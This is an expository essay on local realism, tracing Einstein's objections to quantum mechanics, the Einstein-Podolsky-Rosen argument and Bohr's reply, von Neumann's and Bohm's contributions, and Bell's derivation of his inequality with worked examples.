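# Local realism and the Bell tests: how a commonsense intuition was turned into an experiment

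## Local realism and Einstein's objections to quantum mechanics

Local realism is the assumption that things already have properties that determine the results of measurements on them, and that nothing done far away instantly changes those properties. Most people believe both parts without knowing the term. Quanta Magazine's *A Strange Quantum Theorem Has Killed Einstein's Reality* (2026) gives the example of a red billiard ball, which is red even in the dark. The redness belongs to the ball, not to an instrument or the person reading it. Under the second part of the assumption, painting a ball in Vienna has no immediate effect on a ball in Sydney.

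Closer observation of everyday objects cannot test this conviction, and physicists could test it only after restating it several times. Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen stated it as premises in 1935. In 1964, John Bell derived from such premises a numerical limit that quantum mechanics violates. John Clauser and Stuart Freedman ran the first experiment in 1972, others spent four decades closing loopholes, and experiments completed in 2015 found the limit violated. Physicists still dispute what to give up in response. Crease and Elia (2022), in *Bohr, Einstein and Bell*, credit the 1935 paper with treating reality as a testable hypothesis for the first time in modern science. That is generous, since the paper contains no test, which Bell later supplied.

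In a 1979 Scientific American article, the physicist Bernard d'Espagnat based "local realistic theories" on three assumptions rather than two: that a reality independent of observers causes the regularities we see, that one may generalise from consistent observations, and that no influence travels faster than light. He remarked that people often regard all three as established or even self-evident truths.

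### The physics the argument needs

Quantum mechanics, which Werner Heisenberg, Erwin Schrödinger and others developed in 1925 and 1926, describes a system by a quantum state, or wave function, written ψ. Physicists use the state to calculate probabilities. For a single electron, |ψ|² at any place gives the chance of finding the electron there. Even someone who knows the state exactly cannot, in general, predict the result of the next measurement.

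No quantum state specifies both an electron's position and its momentum exactly. If Δx is the spread in position and Δp the spread in momentum, the product Δx·Δp is always at least ħ/2, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The smaller one spread is, the larger the minimum for the other. This leaves open whether the electron still has an exact position and an exact momentum that the state omits. Physicists use the term hidden variables, written λ, for properties beyond the quantum state that would help determine measurement results.

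Polarisation, a property of light, is easier to work with than position (the spin of an electron behaves in much the same way). An experimenter turns a polariser to some angle, called the setting, and each photon, or particle of light, leaves by one of two exits. The exit is the outcome, which physicists usually write as +1 or −1, with nothing in between. A photon that has just given +1 at one polariser will give +1 at a second, turned by an angle θ from the first, with probability cos²θ. This probability is 1 at 0°, 1/2 at 45° and 0 at 90°.

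Two photons can also have a joint state that cannot be described as a separate state for each photon. Schrödinger named this "entanglement" in 1935. In one such state, each photon gives +1 and −1 equally often at every polariser angle, but the two outcomes always agree when both polarisers are set to the same angle. These predictions do not depend on the distance between the photons.

Distant things can agree for ordinary reasons, as two copies of one newspaper do. An experimenter cannot use entangled photons to send a message, because her colleague at the other end sees the same even mix of +1 and −1 whatever setting she picks. Entanglement therefore does not break relativity's rule that no signal travels faster than light. Locality is stronger than that rule, because it requires that what someone does at one place have no immediate effect on what is real, or on what happens, at a distant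 place, whether or not anyone could use the effect to send a signal.

### Dice

Max Born, a physicist in Göttingen and a close friend of Einstein's, proposed reading the wave as a probability. According to the editors of Einstein's papers at Princeton University Press, Born told Einstein in 1926 that he was treating Schrödinger's wave as a "ghost field" in Einstein's sense of the term. Einstein wrote to Born on 4 December 1926 that quantum mechanics deserved respect but that "an inner voice tells me this is not the genuine article after all" (Princeton University Press translation). He added that he was convinced God "is not playing dice". Decades later, annotating their correspondence for Einstein, Born and Born's *Briefwechsel 1916-1955*, Born remembered the letter as a hard blow and noted that Einstein had given no real reason.

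The popular picture of Einstein as a determinist who could not bear chance comes from that remark. There is some truth in this picture. In 1924 he had written to Hedwig Born, Max's wife, about a proposal by Niels Bohr and two colleagues that atoms emit and absorb light at random. He told her that if an electron could choose the moment and direction of its jump, he would rather be a cobbler, or work in a gaming house, than be a physicist. John Norton quotes the letter in a note to the University of Pittsburgh's *Einstein as the Greatest of the Nineteenth Century Physicists*, along with another from the same spring in which Einstein found the final abandonment of strict causality "very hard" to tolerate.

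Norton also quotes the best evidence against the popular picture, a letter that Wolfgang Pauli, who knew Einstein well, wrote to Born on 31 March 1954 to correct his view of Einstein. Einstein had told Pauli emphatically, and many times, that he did not think determinism was as fundamental as people claimed. He denied that he judged theories by whether they were rigorously deterministic. Pauli wrote that Einstein's point of departure was "realistic" rather than "deterministic". Pauli had no stake in making Einstein look better. In a letter from earlier that month, which the CERN archive lists as *Letter from Pauli to Born* (1954), he called Einstein's belief in an objective state, independent of the experimental arrangement, "a philosophical prejudice".

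Pauli's report is second-hand, and it dates from the year before Einstein died. Norton himself is not sure that Einstein ever made clear which failing troubled him more. But the letters from the 1920s point the same way. Fine (1981), in *Einstein's Critique of Quantum Theory*, went through them and found five criticisms in place by the spring of 1927, before Einstein had seen Heisenberg's paper on uncertainty:

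- The equations did not respect relativity.
- The theory did not recover the ordinary behaviour of large objects well enough.
- It correlated separated objects in ways that seemed to break the principle of action by contact.
- It was statistical and seemed unable to describe an individual system at all.
- The algebra behind the uncertainty limit might hold less widely than physicists supposed.

From 1927 on, Einstein's main objection to quantum mechanics was not to chance, although the popular picture presents it that way. He saw chance as a symptom of a theory that describes averages and leaves out the individual case. He still preferred a lawful world. In 1944 he told Born that Born believed in a God who plays dice, while he himself believed in complete lawfulness "in a world of something objectively existing", and that time would show whose instinct had been right. Even in this remark,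 he paired lawfulness with an objective world.

### Things nobody is looking at

Einstein was bothered that quantum mechanics leaves out the individual case, a concern close to the example of the red ball in the dark. The theory has laws for what one finds on looking, but none for how things are when nobody looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen Argument in Quantum Theory* lists this as a reservation separate from indeterminism. In a September 1950 letter to Born, which Physics Today reprinted as *Albert Einstein to Max Born 1* (2005), Einstein gave the example of a body large enough to see and free to turn about an axis. Its angle and rotation start out as well defined as the theory permits, but the wave function spreads until every angle is about equally probable. Yet when someone shines a torch on the body, it is at one definite angle.

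Einstein acknowledged that the flash does not prove that the body had that angle beforehand. We believe that it did, he wrote, because for large objects we are committed to the requirements of reality. If we are right, ψ left something out, and this is all he meant by calling the description incomplete. He suspected that Born rejected the search for a fuller description because of the old maxim that to be is to be perceived, and he called that a programme, not knowledge. In a comment written in 1969, Born conceded that the description was incomplete but did not consider this a defect. An exact description of a state would need statements of infinite precision, which he thought absurd, so he saw doing without one as progress.

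The example of the turning body doesn't involve distance, so someone could share the complaint without having a view on whether events in one place can affect events in another.

### One electron, one mark

Distance entered Einstein's objections at the fifth Solvay conference, where leading physicists met in Brussels in October 1927. In the proceedings, translated in Bacciagaluppi and Valentini's *Quantum Theory at the Crossroads*, Einstein asks his colleagues to imagine a screen with a tiny hole and, behind it, a large hemispherical photographic film. The wave of any electron that passes through the hole spreads evenly towards every part of the film, but the electron leaves a mark at only one point.

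Einstein saw two ways to interpret the electron's wave. It might describe a whole cloud of electrons but no single one, or it might completely describe each electron. In the second case, no spot on the film is special before the mark appears, since the wave reaches every spot with equal strength. Once one mark appears, something must instantly stop the wave from making another elsewhere. Einstein called this "an entirely peculiar mechanism of action at a distance" and thought it contradicted relativity. He wanted to keep the wave and add a particle with a definite position throughout its path, as Louis de Broglie had proposed at the same meeting. Such a position was later called a hidden variable.

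Bohr replied that he did not understand precisely what Einstein's point was, and politely suggested that the fault was his own. Einstein was asking whether there is a thing in one place before the electron's mark appears. Answering that one electron can obviously make only one mark does not settle the question, because it assumes that there is.

Bacciagaluppi and Valentini illustrate the difficulty with a simplified version from the physicist Lucien Hardy. A single particle meets a half-silvered mirror, with a detector on each of the two paths leading from it. If half the wave reached each detector and each fired independently with a probability of one half, both would fire in a quarter of the runs and neither in another quarter. But with ideal detectors, exactly one fires every time. Either the particle was on one path all along and the wave function omitted that fact, or what happens at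 one detector immediately determines what happens at the other.

A theory can be indeterministic without being nonlocal, and vice versa. If the mirror sends each particle down one path by pure chance, no action at a distance is involved, whereas Newton's theory of gravity is strictly deterministic but full of action at a distance. Einstein could therefore have accepted chance at the mirror and still objected to the spread-out wave. The example also shows why local realism seemed so plausible in 1927: a particle with a definite path explains everything the detectors do. Challenging that explanation requires entangled pairs and a choice of settings, and nobody at Brussels had thought of using them for this purpose.

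Einstein may have been thinking about locality even in the letter about dice. In the next line, which people seldom quote, he complains of "waves in 3n-dimensional space" and ends with an ellipsis. The wave function of n particles is defined on an abstract space with three dimensions for every particle, rather than on ordinary space. At Brussels, Einstein objected that forces which act only over short distances are less natural to express in that abstract space.

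Einstein wrote to Max Born on 3 March 1947 that he could not seriously believe in quantum mechanics because it clashed with the principle that physics should represent a reality in time and space, without "spukhafte Fernwirkungen" (spooky actions at a distance). This principle combines reality and locality, and is roughly what local realism means. A few lines later, he predicted a theory that would connect facts rather than probabilities, but admitted he had no logical grounds for this and could only call on his little finger as a witness.

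### Why locality looked like more than taste

The history of physics gave Einstein stronger support for locality. In Newton's law, the pull between two bodies depends on where both are now, so moving the Sun would instantly change its pull on the Earth. Newton thought it absurd that matter could act across empty space, and told the scholar Richard Bentley so in 1693, but his successors came to accept the idea because the law worked. In the nineteenth century, Michael Faraday and James Clerk Maxwell replaced electric and magnetic action at a distance with fields, in which a disturbance passes from each point to its neighbours at the speed of light. Einstein's general relativity of 1915 did the same for gravity, so that if the Sun moved, the Earth would respond about eight minutes later.

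Einstein's special theory of relativity had shown in 1905 that observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are simultaneous. For some of them, an influence that travelled faster than light would arrive before it set out. By 1927, action at a distance therefore seemed to be a sign that a theory was unfinished. Schrödinger made this criticism of his own field at the Brussels meeting that year. He said that the new mechanics still corresponded to the old mechanics of actions at a distance, and would fail wherever the time light takes to cross the system mattered.

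The belief in locality that Einstein defended was partly learned. Physicists had worked very successfully without locality for most of two centuries. They came to insist on it because local theories kept replacing nonlocal ones.

Einstein had also used this kind of argument successfully before, at Salzburg in 1909. He considered an electron that strikes a metal plate and produces X-rays, which knock an electron out of a second plate. The second electron moves about as fast as the first, and on the evidence then available, its speed did not depend on the distance between the plates. A wave spreading in all directions should have weakened with distance. Einstein argued that a compact parcel of energy must have crossed the gap, unless the wave's energy somehow gathered from a wide region into a point. Few physicists believed in such parcels until the 1920s, when X-ray scattering experiments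 persuaded most of them. Bacciagaluppi and Valentini point out that the Brussels argument has the same form, with an electron in place of the light. They add that Bell's work has since undercut the premise, but that both arguments were compelling before Bell and should have been taken more seriously.

In an essay he sent to Born in 1948, Einstein went further, arguing that physics deals with things we take to exist in their own right, and that things in different parts of space exist independently of one another. He acknowledged that this idea comes from everyday thinking, but he could not see how anyone would formulate or test a physical law without it. He also defended the principle that an outside influence on one thing cannot immediately affect a distant one. If physicists abandoned that principle entirely, he argued, they would have no isolated systems to experiment on.

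Born answered with the example of a beam of light that a crystal splits in two. Measuring the polarisation of one part tells you that of the other, however far away it is, and he concluded that things with a common origin need not be independent. The example doesn't address Einstein's point, because it shows only that one can learn about B by looking at A. Einstein had ruled out changing B by acting on A, and a common origin explains the beams without any such change. Einstein replied that Born's letter had not kept to his logical scheme. In 1964, Bell worked out how much a common origin can explain.

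A better objection is that Einstein's argument supports only a weaker principle than the one he needed. To test a law in one laboratory, a physicist needs the statistics there not to depend on what people are doing elsewhere. Quantum mechanics guarantees this, as the even mix of +1 and −1 illustrates, and physicists have tested the theory for a century without trouble. Science might well be impossible if locality were dropped altogether, but it remains possible if locality fails only in ways that nobody can use to send a signal.

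Einstein acknowledged that logic alone does not establish the independent existence of distant things. Physicists who took quantum mechanics to be final would give up this assumption, he wrote in the same essay, and could fairly say that the theory makes no explicit use of it. But he had reviewed the phenomena he knew, including those that quantum mechanics handles so well, and had found no fact that made it likely that physicists would have to give it up.

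## Stating the intuition as premises: the argument of Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen

After Brussels, Einstein turned from single electrons to pairs of objects that interact and then separate, so that a measurement on one gives information about the other. He described such a case in an April 1932 letter to the physicist Paul Ehrenfest, which Bacciagaluppi and Crull (2024) translate in *Einstein on EPR*. A pulse of light bounces off a small mass and travels to a distant mirror. While the light is on its way back, an experimenter can choose to measure either its frequency, which gives the momentum of the mass, or its arrival time, which gives the position of the mass. In either case, nobody touches the mass again. Einstein felt compelled to regard both its position and its momentum as real, but he admitted that this was not logically necessary.

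Three years later, he and two younger colleagues in Princeton tried to supply the premises that would make it necessary.

### The argument as published

In *Can Quantum-Mechanical Description of Physical Reality Be Considered Complete?* (1935), Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen distinguished whether a theory is correct, meaning that its predictions agree with experiment, from whether its description is complete. They asked only whether quantum mechanics is complete. They wrote that a theory can be complete only if something in it corresponds to each element of physical reality.

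Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen proposed a way to recognise some of what is real, which physicists now call the criterion of reality. If we can predict the value of a quantity with certainty, "without in any way disturbing a system", then something real in the system corresponds to that quantity. This is not a definition of reality, because a quantity that doesn't meet the criterion may also be real.

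If a particle's quantum state gives its momentum exactly, anyone can predict the momentum, so the momentum is real. A position measurement is equally likely to find the particle anywhere, and it would disturb the particle. The usual conclusion was that such a particle has no position, but Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen pointed out that it might have one that the wave function leaves out. So either the quantum description is incomplete, or a particle's position and momentum are never both real at the same time.

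To decide between these, they considered two particles that interact and then move apart, with the joint wave function

Ψ(x₁, x₂) = ∫ exp[(2πi/h)(x₁ − x₂ + x₀)p] dp,

where h is Planck's constant and x₀ is a fixed length. Neither particle has a definite position or momentum of its own in this state. But the distance between them is fixed, x₂ − x₁ = x₀, and their total momentum is zero, p₁ + p₂ = 0. The uncertainty limit permits this because it restricts the position and momentum of the same particle. For the difference of the positions and the sum of the momenta, the contributions of the two particles cancel.

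If an experimenter measures the momentum of particle 1 and gets p, the momentum of particle 2 is certain to be −p. If she measures the position of particle 1 instead and gets x, the position of particle 2 is certain to be x + x₀. The particles no longer interact, so whatever she does to particle 1, "no real change can take place in the second system". By the criterion of reality, she can show that either the momentum or the position of particle 2 is real, depending on which she measures. Her choice cannot have changed particle 2, so both must be real. No wave function gives definite values for both, so Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen concluded that the quantum description is incomplete.

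Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen saw that a critic could avoid their conclusion by insisting that two quantities are real at the same time only when they can be measured or predicted at the same time. They replied that what is real about particle 2 would then depend on what someone did to particle 1, and that "no reasonable definition of reality" could permit this. They believed that a complete theory was possible but did not offer one.

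### Two assumptions and a gap

The argument assumes both locality and separability, though Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen did little to point this out. Howard (1985), in *Einstein on Locality and Separability*, defines separability as the assumption that things in different places each have a real state of their own. A theory can satisfy one assumption without the other. Two particles might have separate states and still affect each other instantly, which would violate locality. Howard interprets quantum mechanics as local but not separable, so that nothing acts at a distance because an entangled pair isn't really two things with two states.

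The philosopher Arthur Fine found a gap between the criterion of reality and locality. The criterion gives a sufficient condition for being real. Locality gives a necessary condition, that whatever is real about particle 2 must be unaffected by anything done to particle 1. Nothing guarantees that the same things meet both conditions. In an earlier version of his article for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fine supposes that measuring particle 1 somehow brings the position of particle 2 into being. By locality, that position is not part of what is real about particle 2, because a distant act affected it. By the criterion, it is real, because the experimenter can predict it with certainty without disturbing anything real about particle 2. Similarly, a woman becomes an aunt when her sister gives birth in another city, but nobody would say that the birth disturbed her. The argument of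 Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen works only if particle 2 does not acquire its position in this way.

In the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, Fine closes the gap by assuming that a particle's real state fixes the values of its quantities, so that no value can change unless the state does. Together with separability, locality and the criterion of reality, this assumption implies that any perfectly correlated quantities on two distant systems had definite values all along. Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen probably intended this assumption, but it makes position a property of the particle alone, which Bohr would not accept.

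### Einstein's own version

Podolsky wrote the paper, and Einstein apparently did not check the text before it went to the journal. On 19 June 1935 he complained to Schrödinger that the main point had been "buried by the erudition", in Howard's translation. He then explained what he had meant, using the example of a ball and two closed boxes.

In a letter, Einstein imagined a ball and two closed boxes. Whenever someone lifts the lids, the ball is in one box or the other. Suppose someone says only that the first box has a one-half chance of containing the ball. Is that a complete description of the situation before anyone looks? One answer is no, because the ball is already in a particular box and the description leaves out which one; another is yes, because the ball is not in either box until someone lifts a lid. A character Einstein called the Talmudist, meaning Bohr, considers talk of reality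 naive and thinks the two answers differ only in wording. Einstein thought nobody could refute the Talmudist without a further principle, which he called the separation principle: the contents of the second box do not depend on what happens to the first. Someone who opens the first box and finds it empty knows that the ball is in the second. If opening the first box did not put it there, it was there already, and the probability of one half was an incomplete description.

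The same reasoning applies to the two particles. Measuring the position of particle 1 lets you infer the position of particle 2. By the separation principle, particle 2 had that position before the measurement. The joint wave function did not specify that position, so it was an incomplete description. The argument does not use the criterion of reality or the particles' momenta, and it does not claim any exception to the uncertainty limit.

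Einstein also gave Schrödinger an argument about the wave function. Measuring different quantities on particle 1 leaves particle 2 with different wave functions. If particle 2's real state is the same in each case, several wave functions correspond to one real state. Einstein did not care whether these wave functions belonged to position and momentum (his phrase was "ist mir wurst", literally "it's sausage to me"). The argument takes completeness to require a one-to-one match between wave functions and real states, a more technical sense than in the ball example. Fine connects the two senses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy by explaining that different wave functions give different values for some quantity, so each leaves out something that the other includes.

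In 1949, in his reply to the contributors to a volume on his work, Einstein argued that physicists had to give up either the claim that the wave function is a complete description or the claim that the real states of distant objects are independent of each other.

Einstein's complaint was now a conditional statement. If distant things have their own real states, if nothing done to one immediately changes the other, and if quantum mechanics is right about the perfect correlations, then the wave function leaves something out. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. A physicist could repair the published argument by assuming from the start that particles always have definite properties, but as Howard points out, that would beg the question. In Einstein's version, the definite position follows from the premises, a step Bell would later use.

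Giving up locality does not by itself make the wave function complete. In August 1935, Einstein described to Schrödinger a charge of gunpowder that will explode by itself at some time, on average within a year. After a year, its wave function is a blend of exploded and unexploded powder, although the powder must be one or the other. Schrödinger replied in September with his cat example. Neither example involves distant objects, and nor does Einstein's later one of the turning body.

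### Bohr's reply

Bohr (1935) replied in the same journal five months later, in *Can Quantum-Mechanical Description of Physical Reality be Considered Complete?* He accepted the predictions and noted that the quantum formalism already covered such measurements. He objected to the criterion of reality because he thought its wording about not disturbing a system was ambiguous.

Bohr illustrated his reply with a rigid plate that has two narrow parallel slits, with one particle passing through each. An experimenter who measures the plate's momentum before and after knows the total momentum of the particles, and the spacing of the slits gives her the distance between them. To measure the position of particle 1, she needs an instrument fixed to the support that serves as her frame of reference. She then learns where the plate was, and so where particle 2 was. But particle 1 has passed an unknown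 amount of momentum into the support, so she can no longer use the conservation of momentum to predict the momentum of particle 2. If she measures the momentum of particle 1 instead, she loses her basis for predicting the position of particle 2.

Bohr conceded that there was "no question of a mechanical disturbance" of particle 2. But he wrote that measuring particle 1 has "an influence on the very conditions which define the possible types of predictions" about particle 2. He considered these conditions part of anything that can properly be called "physical reality".

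This was a large concession, because until 1935 Bohr had attributed the uncertainty limit to an uncontrollable physical exchange between an instrument and the thing it measures, and no instrument touches particle 2. Fine (2007), in *Bohr's Response to EPR*, sees Bohr's reply as a retreat from physics to a doctrine about meaning.

It is also hard to find a premise that Bohr could comfortably deny. If the conditions for prediction are part of what is real about particle 2, then measuring particle 1 immediately changes what is real somewhere else, and locality is false. But on 21 March 1935, four days before the journal received the Einstein paper, Bohr had rejected this kind of influence, calling it "completely incomprehensible" that an electron passing through one hole should be influenced by whether another hole was open.

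Bohr could say that it is meaningless to speak of the position of particle 2 until someone has arranged to measure position. Position would then be a relation, like being an aunt, and it could change without anything acting on the particle. But a woman whose sister had no child last week was definitely not an aunt last week. Bohr needed there to be no answer to whether the particle had a position before the measurement was arranged.

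Bohr's example of the slits also addresses an argument that uses both position and momentum, whereas Einstein's argument used only position. Either particle 2 had a position before particle 1 was measured, in which case the wave function was incomplete, or the measurement on particle 1 gave the distant particle 2 its position.

Michael Dickson defends Bohr by suggesting that he accepted only a weak rule against disturbance: if a measurement on particle 1 lets us infer a position for particle 2, then particle 2 would have had a position even without the measurement. Fine replies that even this weak rule leads to Einstein's conclusion. *Bohr on EPR, the Quantum Postulate, Determinism, and Contextuality* (Hall, 2024) also defends Bohr, reconstructing his reply on general physical grounds. When Bohr reread his 1935 reply in 1949, he regretted its "inefficiency of expression". His best reply would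 probably have been to deny separability and hold that the pair has a single state, with no separate fact about particle 2. That position is respectable and close to Howard's view of quantum mechanics, but Bohr did not state it in 1935.

### Why nobody could test the disagreement

Most physicists thought that Bohr had won, or that it did not matter who had. An experiment could not settle the dispute, because Einstein and Bohr expected the same results. If experimenters measured both particles' positions, the positions would differ by x₀, and if they measured both momenta, the momenta would add up to zero. Two particles that already had opposite momenta and positions x₀ apart when they set out would give these results, and so would two particles in the quantum state as Bohr understood it.

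An experimenter could measure the position of particle 1 and the momentum of particle 2, then infer the position of particle 2 from the first measurement. She could not check the inferred position, because measuring the momentum of particle 2 would have disturbed its position. Einstein could therefore call both the inferred position and the measured momentum real, and Bohr could deny that both were, without either of them contradicting the data.

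In *Reply to Criticisms* (1949), Einstein accepted that the testable relations in quantum mechanics were complete, within the limits set by the uncertainty relation, but he thought the theory's description of physical reality was incomplete. In a letter to Born of 31 March 1954, Pauli borrowed a comparison from the physicist Otto Stern: one should no more worry about whether something exists that nobody can know anything about than about how many angels can sit on the point of a needle. Pauli thought Einstein's questions were always of this kind. This was a fair account of the experiments proposed by then, but Pauli wrongly assumed that nobody would find a better experiment.

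Schrödinger had come closer to disagreeing about facts. In a letter to Einstein of 7 June 1935, he returned to his Brussels complaint about travel times and added that the usual treatment of two separating systems might therefore be wrong. If so, the correlations might fail at a distance, which an experiment could show. But he had no rival theory that predicted when or by how much.

### Von Neumann's proof and Bohm's theory

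Many physicists also believed that mathematics had already ruled out the completion of quantum mechanics that Einstein wanted. According to Bacciagaluppi and Crull, Born told a scientific society in Göttingen in November 1928 that one could show with mathematical exactness that no such completion was possible. He was echoing a proof that the mathematician John von Neumann had presented a year earlier. Von Neumann gave the proof its best-known form in his 1932 book on the foundations of quantum mechanics.

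In any quantum state, the average of the sum of two quantities equals the sum of their averages, even when nobody can measure both quantities at once. Von Neumann assumed in his proof that this also holds for a group of particles with the same hidden variables λ. If λ fixes every result, each quantity has only one value in such a group, which is also its average, so the value of the sum must equal the sum of the values.

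Electron spin shows why no assignment of values can satisfy von Neumann's rule. In suitable units, an electron's spin along any direction is always +1 or −1. For two directions at right angles, quantum mechanics represents the sum of the spins as √2 times the spin along the direction halfway between them, so measuring the sum always gives +√2 or −√2. But adding two numbers that are each +1 or −1 gives 2, 0 or −2, never ±√2. Von Neumann concluded that hidden variables could exist only if quantum mechanics were false.

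Grete Hermann, a German mathematician and philosopher, identified the weak step in 1935. Measuring the spin along the halfway direction requires turning the magnet to a new angle, not measuring the other two spins and adding the results, so the individual values need not add. The rule holds for averages over quantum states, but von Neumann had extended it without justification to the finer groups that hidden variables would define. Hardly anyone noticed her criticism, and Bell made the same objection independently in a paper published in 1966. The philosopher Jeffrey Bub has since argued that von Neumann meant to prove a more modest claim, only about hidden variables that keep the quantum way of representing quantities. Even if Bub is right, physicists had long cited the proof for the stronger claim.

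In 1952 the American physicist David Bohm published a theory of the kind the proof supposedly excluded. He developed de Broglie's idea of particles with definite positions whose motion is guided by the wave function. If the starting positions are spread according to |ψ|², the theory gives the same statistics as quantum mechanics. The result of a spin measurement depends on the arrangement of the apparatus as well as on the particle, so the values for different directions don't have to add.

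Bohm gave up locality to do this. In his theory, the velocity of each particle depends on where all the particles entangled with it are at that moment, however far away. The theory rejects both claims in Einstein's dilemma, that the wave function is complete and that distant things are independent. Einstein told Born in May 1952 that this way seemed to him "too cheap". But Bohm had shown that hidden variables were possible, and it was now reasonable to ask whether they could also be local.

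### Bohm's spin version

In a 1951 textbook, a year before he published his theory, Bohm made the thought experiment of Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen much simpler by replacing position and momentum with spin. He took up their argument to answer it in the spirit of Bohr. In his version, a molecule with zero total spin breaks into two atoms, which fly apart. An experimenter at each end picks a direction and measures the spin of one atom along it. If both pick the same direction, the results are always opposite, so either can predict the other's result with certainty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the arguments about separability, locality and completeness carry over unchanged.

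Spin had practical advantages. No laboratory can exactly prepare the idealised 1935 wave function, which even in theory fixes the distance between the particles only for a moment. Bohm's spin state is an ordinary quantum state that persists as the atoms separate. Each measurement has only two possible outcomes, which an experimenter can count. In 1957 Bohm and Yakir Aharonov outlined how an experiment might check the correlations, although the difficulty of producing and tracking the atoms seems to have delayed attempts at Bohm's version.

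In the spin version, unlike the one with position and momentum, the two experimenters can also turn their instruments to different angles, by any amount they like. Quantum mechanics then predicts that the outcomes will be only partly correlated, to a degree that depends on the angle between the instruments, whereas Einstein and Bohr had argued only about perfect correlations.

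## Deriving a prediction that can fail: Bell's theorem

John Bell, a physicist from Northern Ireland who worked mainly on high-energy theory at CERN, near Geneva, came to Bohm's spin experiment through Bohm's hidden-variable theory. In his review criticising von Neumann's proof, he noted that in Bohm's theory the setting of one instrument affects the result at a distant one. He knew of no proof that any hidden-variable account of quantum mechanics must share this feature, and wrote that it might be interesting to look for one. He soon found one himself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bell's Theorem* (2004), an editorial mishap delayed the review until 1966, after the paper with his proof had appeared.

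### Results fixed in advance

In *On the Einstein Podolsky Rosen Paradox*, Bell (1964) used Bohm's pair of particles. Two experimenters, usually called Alice and Bob, each measure the spin of one particle, Alice along a direction a and Bob along a direction b. When the two directions are the same, their results are always opposite.

Bell then followed Einstein's reasoning. If Alice can predict Bob's distant result by first measuring her own particle along the same direction, and her choice of direction does not influence his result, then something must already have fixed his result. She could have picked any direction, so the hidden variables λ must fix the results for all of them.

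Bell put almost no restriction on λ. It could be one number, a long list or a set of functions, and different parts of it could belong to different particles. He required only that λ and the local direction together fix each result:

A(a, λ) = ±1 and B(b, λ) = ±1.

Locality requires that Alice's result A not depend on Bob's setting b, and that Bob's result B not depend on Alice's setting a, so each function leaves out the other person's setting.

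The value of λ varies from pair to pair with some probability distribution ρ(λ). The correlation P(a, b) is the average product of the two results:

P(a, b) = ∫ ρ(λ) A(a, λ) B(b, λ) dλ.

The product is +1 when the results match and −1 when they are opposite, so P is the fraction of pairs that match minus the fraction that don't. Alice and Bob can estimate P by comparing their notebooks, without knowing anything about λ. Quantum mechanics predicts P(a, b) = −a·b, which equals −cos θ for directions an angle θ apart. The remaining question was whether any choice of ρ, A and B could produce that curve.

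### The angles that everyone had considered

Before giving his proof, Bell built a local theory that comes close. Suppose each pair carries an arrow λ, which is equally likely to point in any direction in space. Alice's particle gives +1 if the arrow lies within 90° of a, and −1 otherwise. Bob's particle follows the opposite rule for b. When a and b are the same, the results are always opposite. When they are an angle θ apart, the results match only if the arrow falls in the gap between the two rules, which takes up a fraction θ/π of all directions (with θ in radians). The correlation is therefore

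P(a, b) = −1 + 2θ/π.

| Angle between a and b | Bell's local model | Quantum mechanics |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | −1 | −1 |
| 45° | −0.5 | −0.707 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 |
| 135° | +0.5 | +0.707 |
| 180° | +1 | +1 |

The local model and quantum mechanics agree exactly at 0°, 90° and 180°. At 45°, the local model predicts matching results in 25% of pairs, but quantum mechanics predicts them in only 14.6%.

Bell (1981) remarked in *Bertlmann's Socks and the Nature of Reality* that the whole discussion had long kept to those three angles. The experiments that Einstein and Bohr argued over fit this pattern, because measuring the same quantity on both particles corresponds to 0°, and measuring position on one and momentum on the other corresponds to 90°. Local theories can match quantum mechanics in both cases, so thirty years of argument about these experiments could not produce a test. Nothing technical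 prevented anyone from considering other angles. The formula −cos θ follows from ordinary quantum mechanics, and anyone who had tried to reproduce it at 45° with a simple local theory would have had difficulty.

Two further models in Bell's paper narrow down the source of the conflict with quantum mechanics. In one, hidden variables reproduce all the spin statistics of a single particle, so the conflict doesn't come from spin itself. In the other, Bell gives up locality by letting Alice's result depend on Bob's direction as well as her own, which makes it easy to reproduce the −cos θ curve exactly.

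### Bell's inequality

The arrow was only one model, and a cleverer one might have done better. Bell's proof rules out all of them at once. It uses three directions, a, b and c. Since Alice and Bob always get opposite results along the same direction, B(b, λ) = −A(b, λ), and Bell could write the correlation using A alone:

P(a, b) = −∫ ρ(λ) A(a, λ) A(b, λ) dλ.

He then subtracted the same expression for a and c. Because A(b, λ) is +1 or −1, its square is 1, which allows the difference to take the form

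P(a, b) − P(a, c) = ∫ ρ(λ) A(a, λ) A(b, λ) [A(b, λ) A(c, λ) − 1] dλ.

The product in front of the bracket is +1 or −1, so it can change the sign of the bracket but not its size. The size of the whole difference is therefore at most the average of 1 − A(b, λ) A(c, λ), and that average is 1 + P(b, c). This gives Bell's inequality:

1 + P(b, c) ≥ |P(a, b) − P(a, c)|.

Now let a and c be perpendicular, with b midway between them. Quantum mechanics gives P(a, b) = P(b, c) = −0.707 and P(a, c) = 0. The left side is 0.293 and the right side is 0.707, so the inequality fails. The arrow model gives 0.5 on both sides, which is the limit for a local theory. Clauser and Shimony (1978), in *Bell's theorem*, used an example with a larger violation, in which a and c are 120° apart and b is at 60° to both. The left side is then 1/2 and the right side is 1.

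In 1981 Bell explained the same result without integrals, using an example borrowed from d'Espagnat. Consider which new socks would survive washing at 0°C, at 45°C and at 90°C. Take any sock that would survive at 0° but not at 90°. If it would survive at 45°, it belongs to the group that would survive at 45° but not at 90°. If it would not survive at 45°, it belongs to the group that would survive at 0° but not at 45°. So the socks that would survive at 0° but not at 90° can never outnumber those two groups combined.

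Nobody can check this on single socks, because a sock that has been washed once is either ruined or no longer new. But with pairs of socks that behave alike, one sock can go into the cold wash and its partner into the hot one. The same method works for pairs of particles, using magnets turned to 0°, 45° and 90°. Since partners behave oppositely at the same angle, a particle that would pass at 0° and fail at 45° has a partner that would pass at 45°. Quantum mechanics gives a probability of 0.073 that one particle passes at 0° and the other at 45°, and the same for 45° and 90°. For 0° and 90° it gives 0.25, which is more than the sum of the other two probabilities, 0.146.

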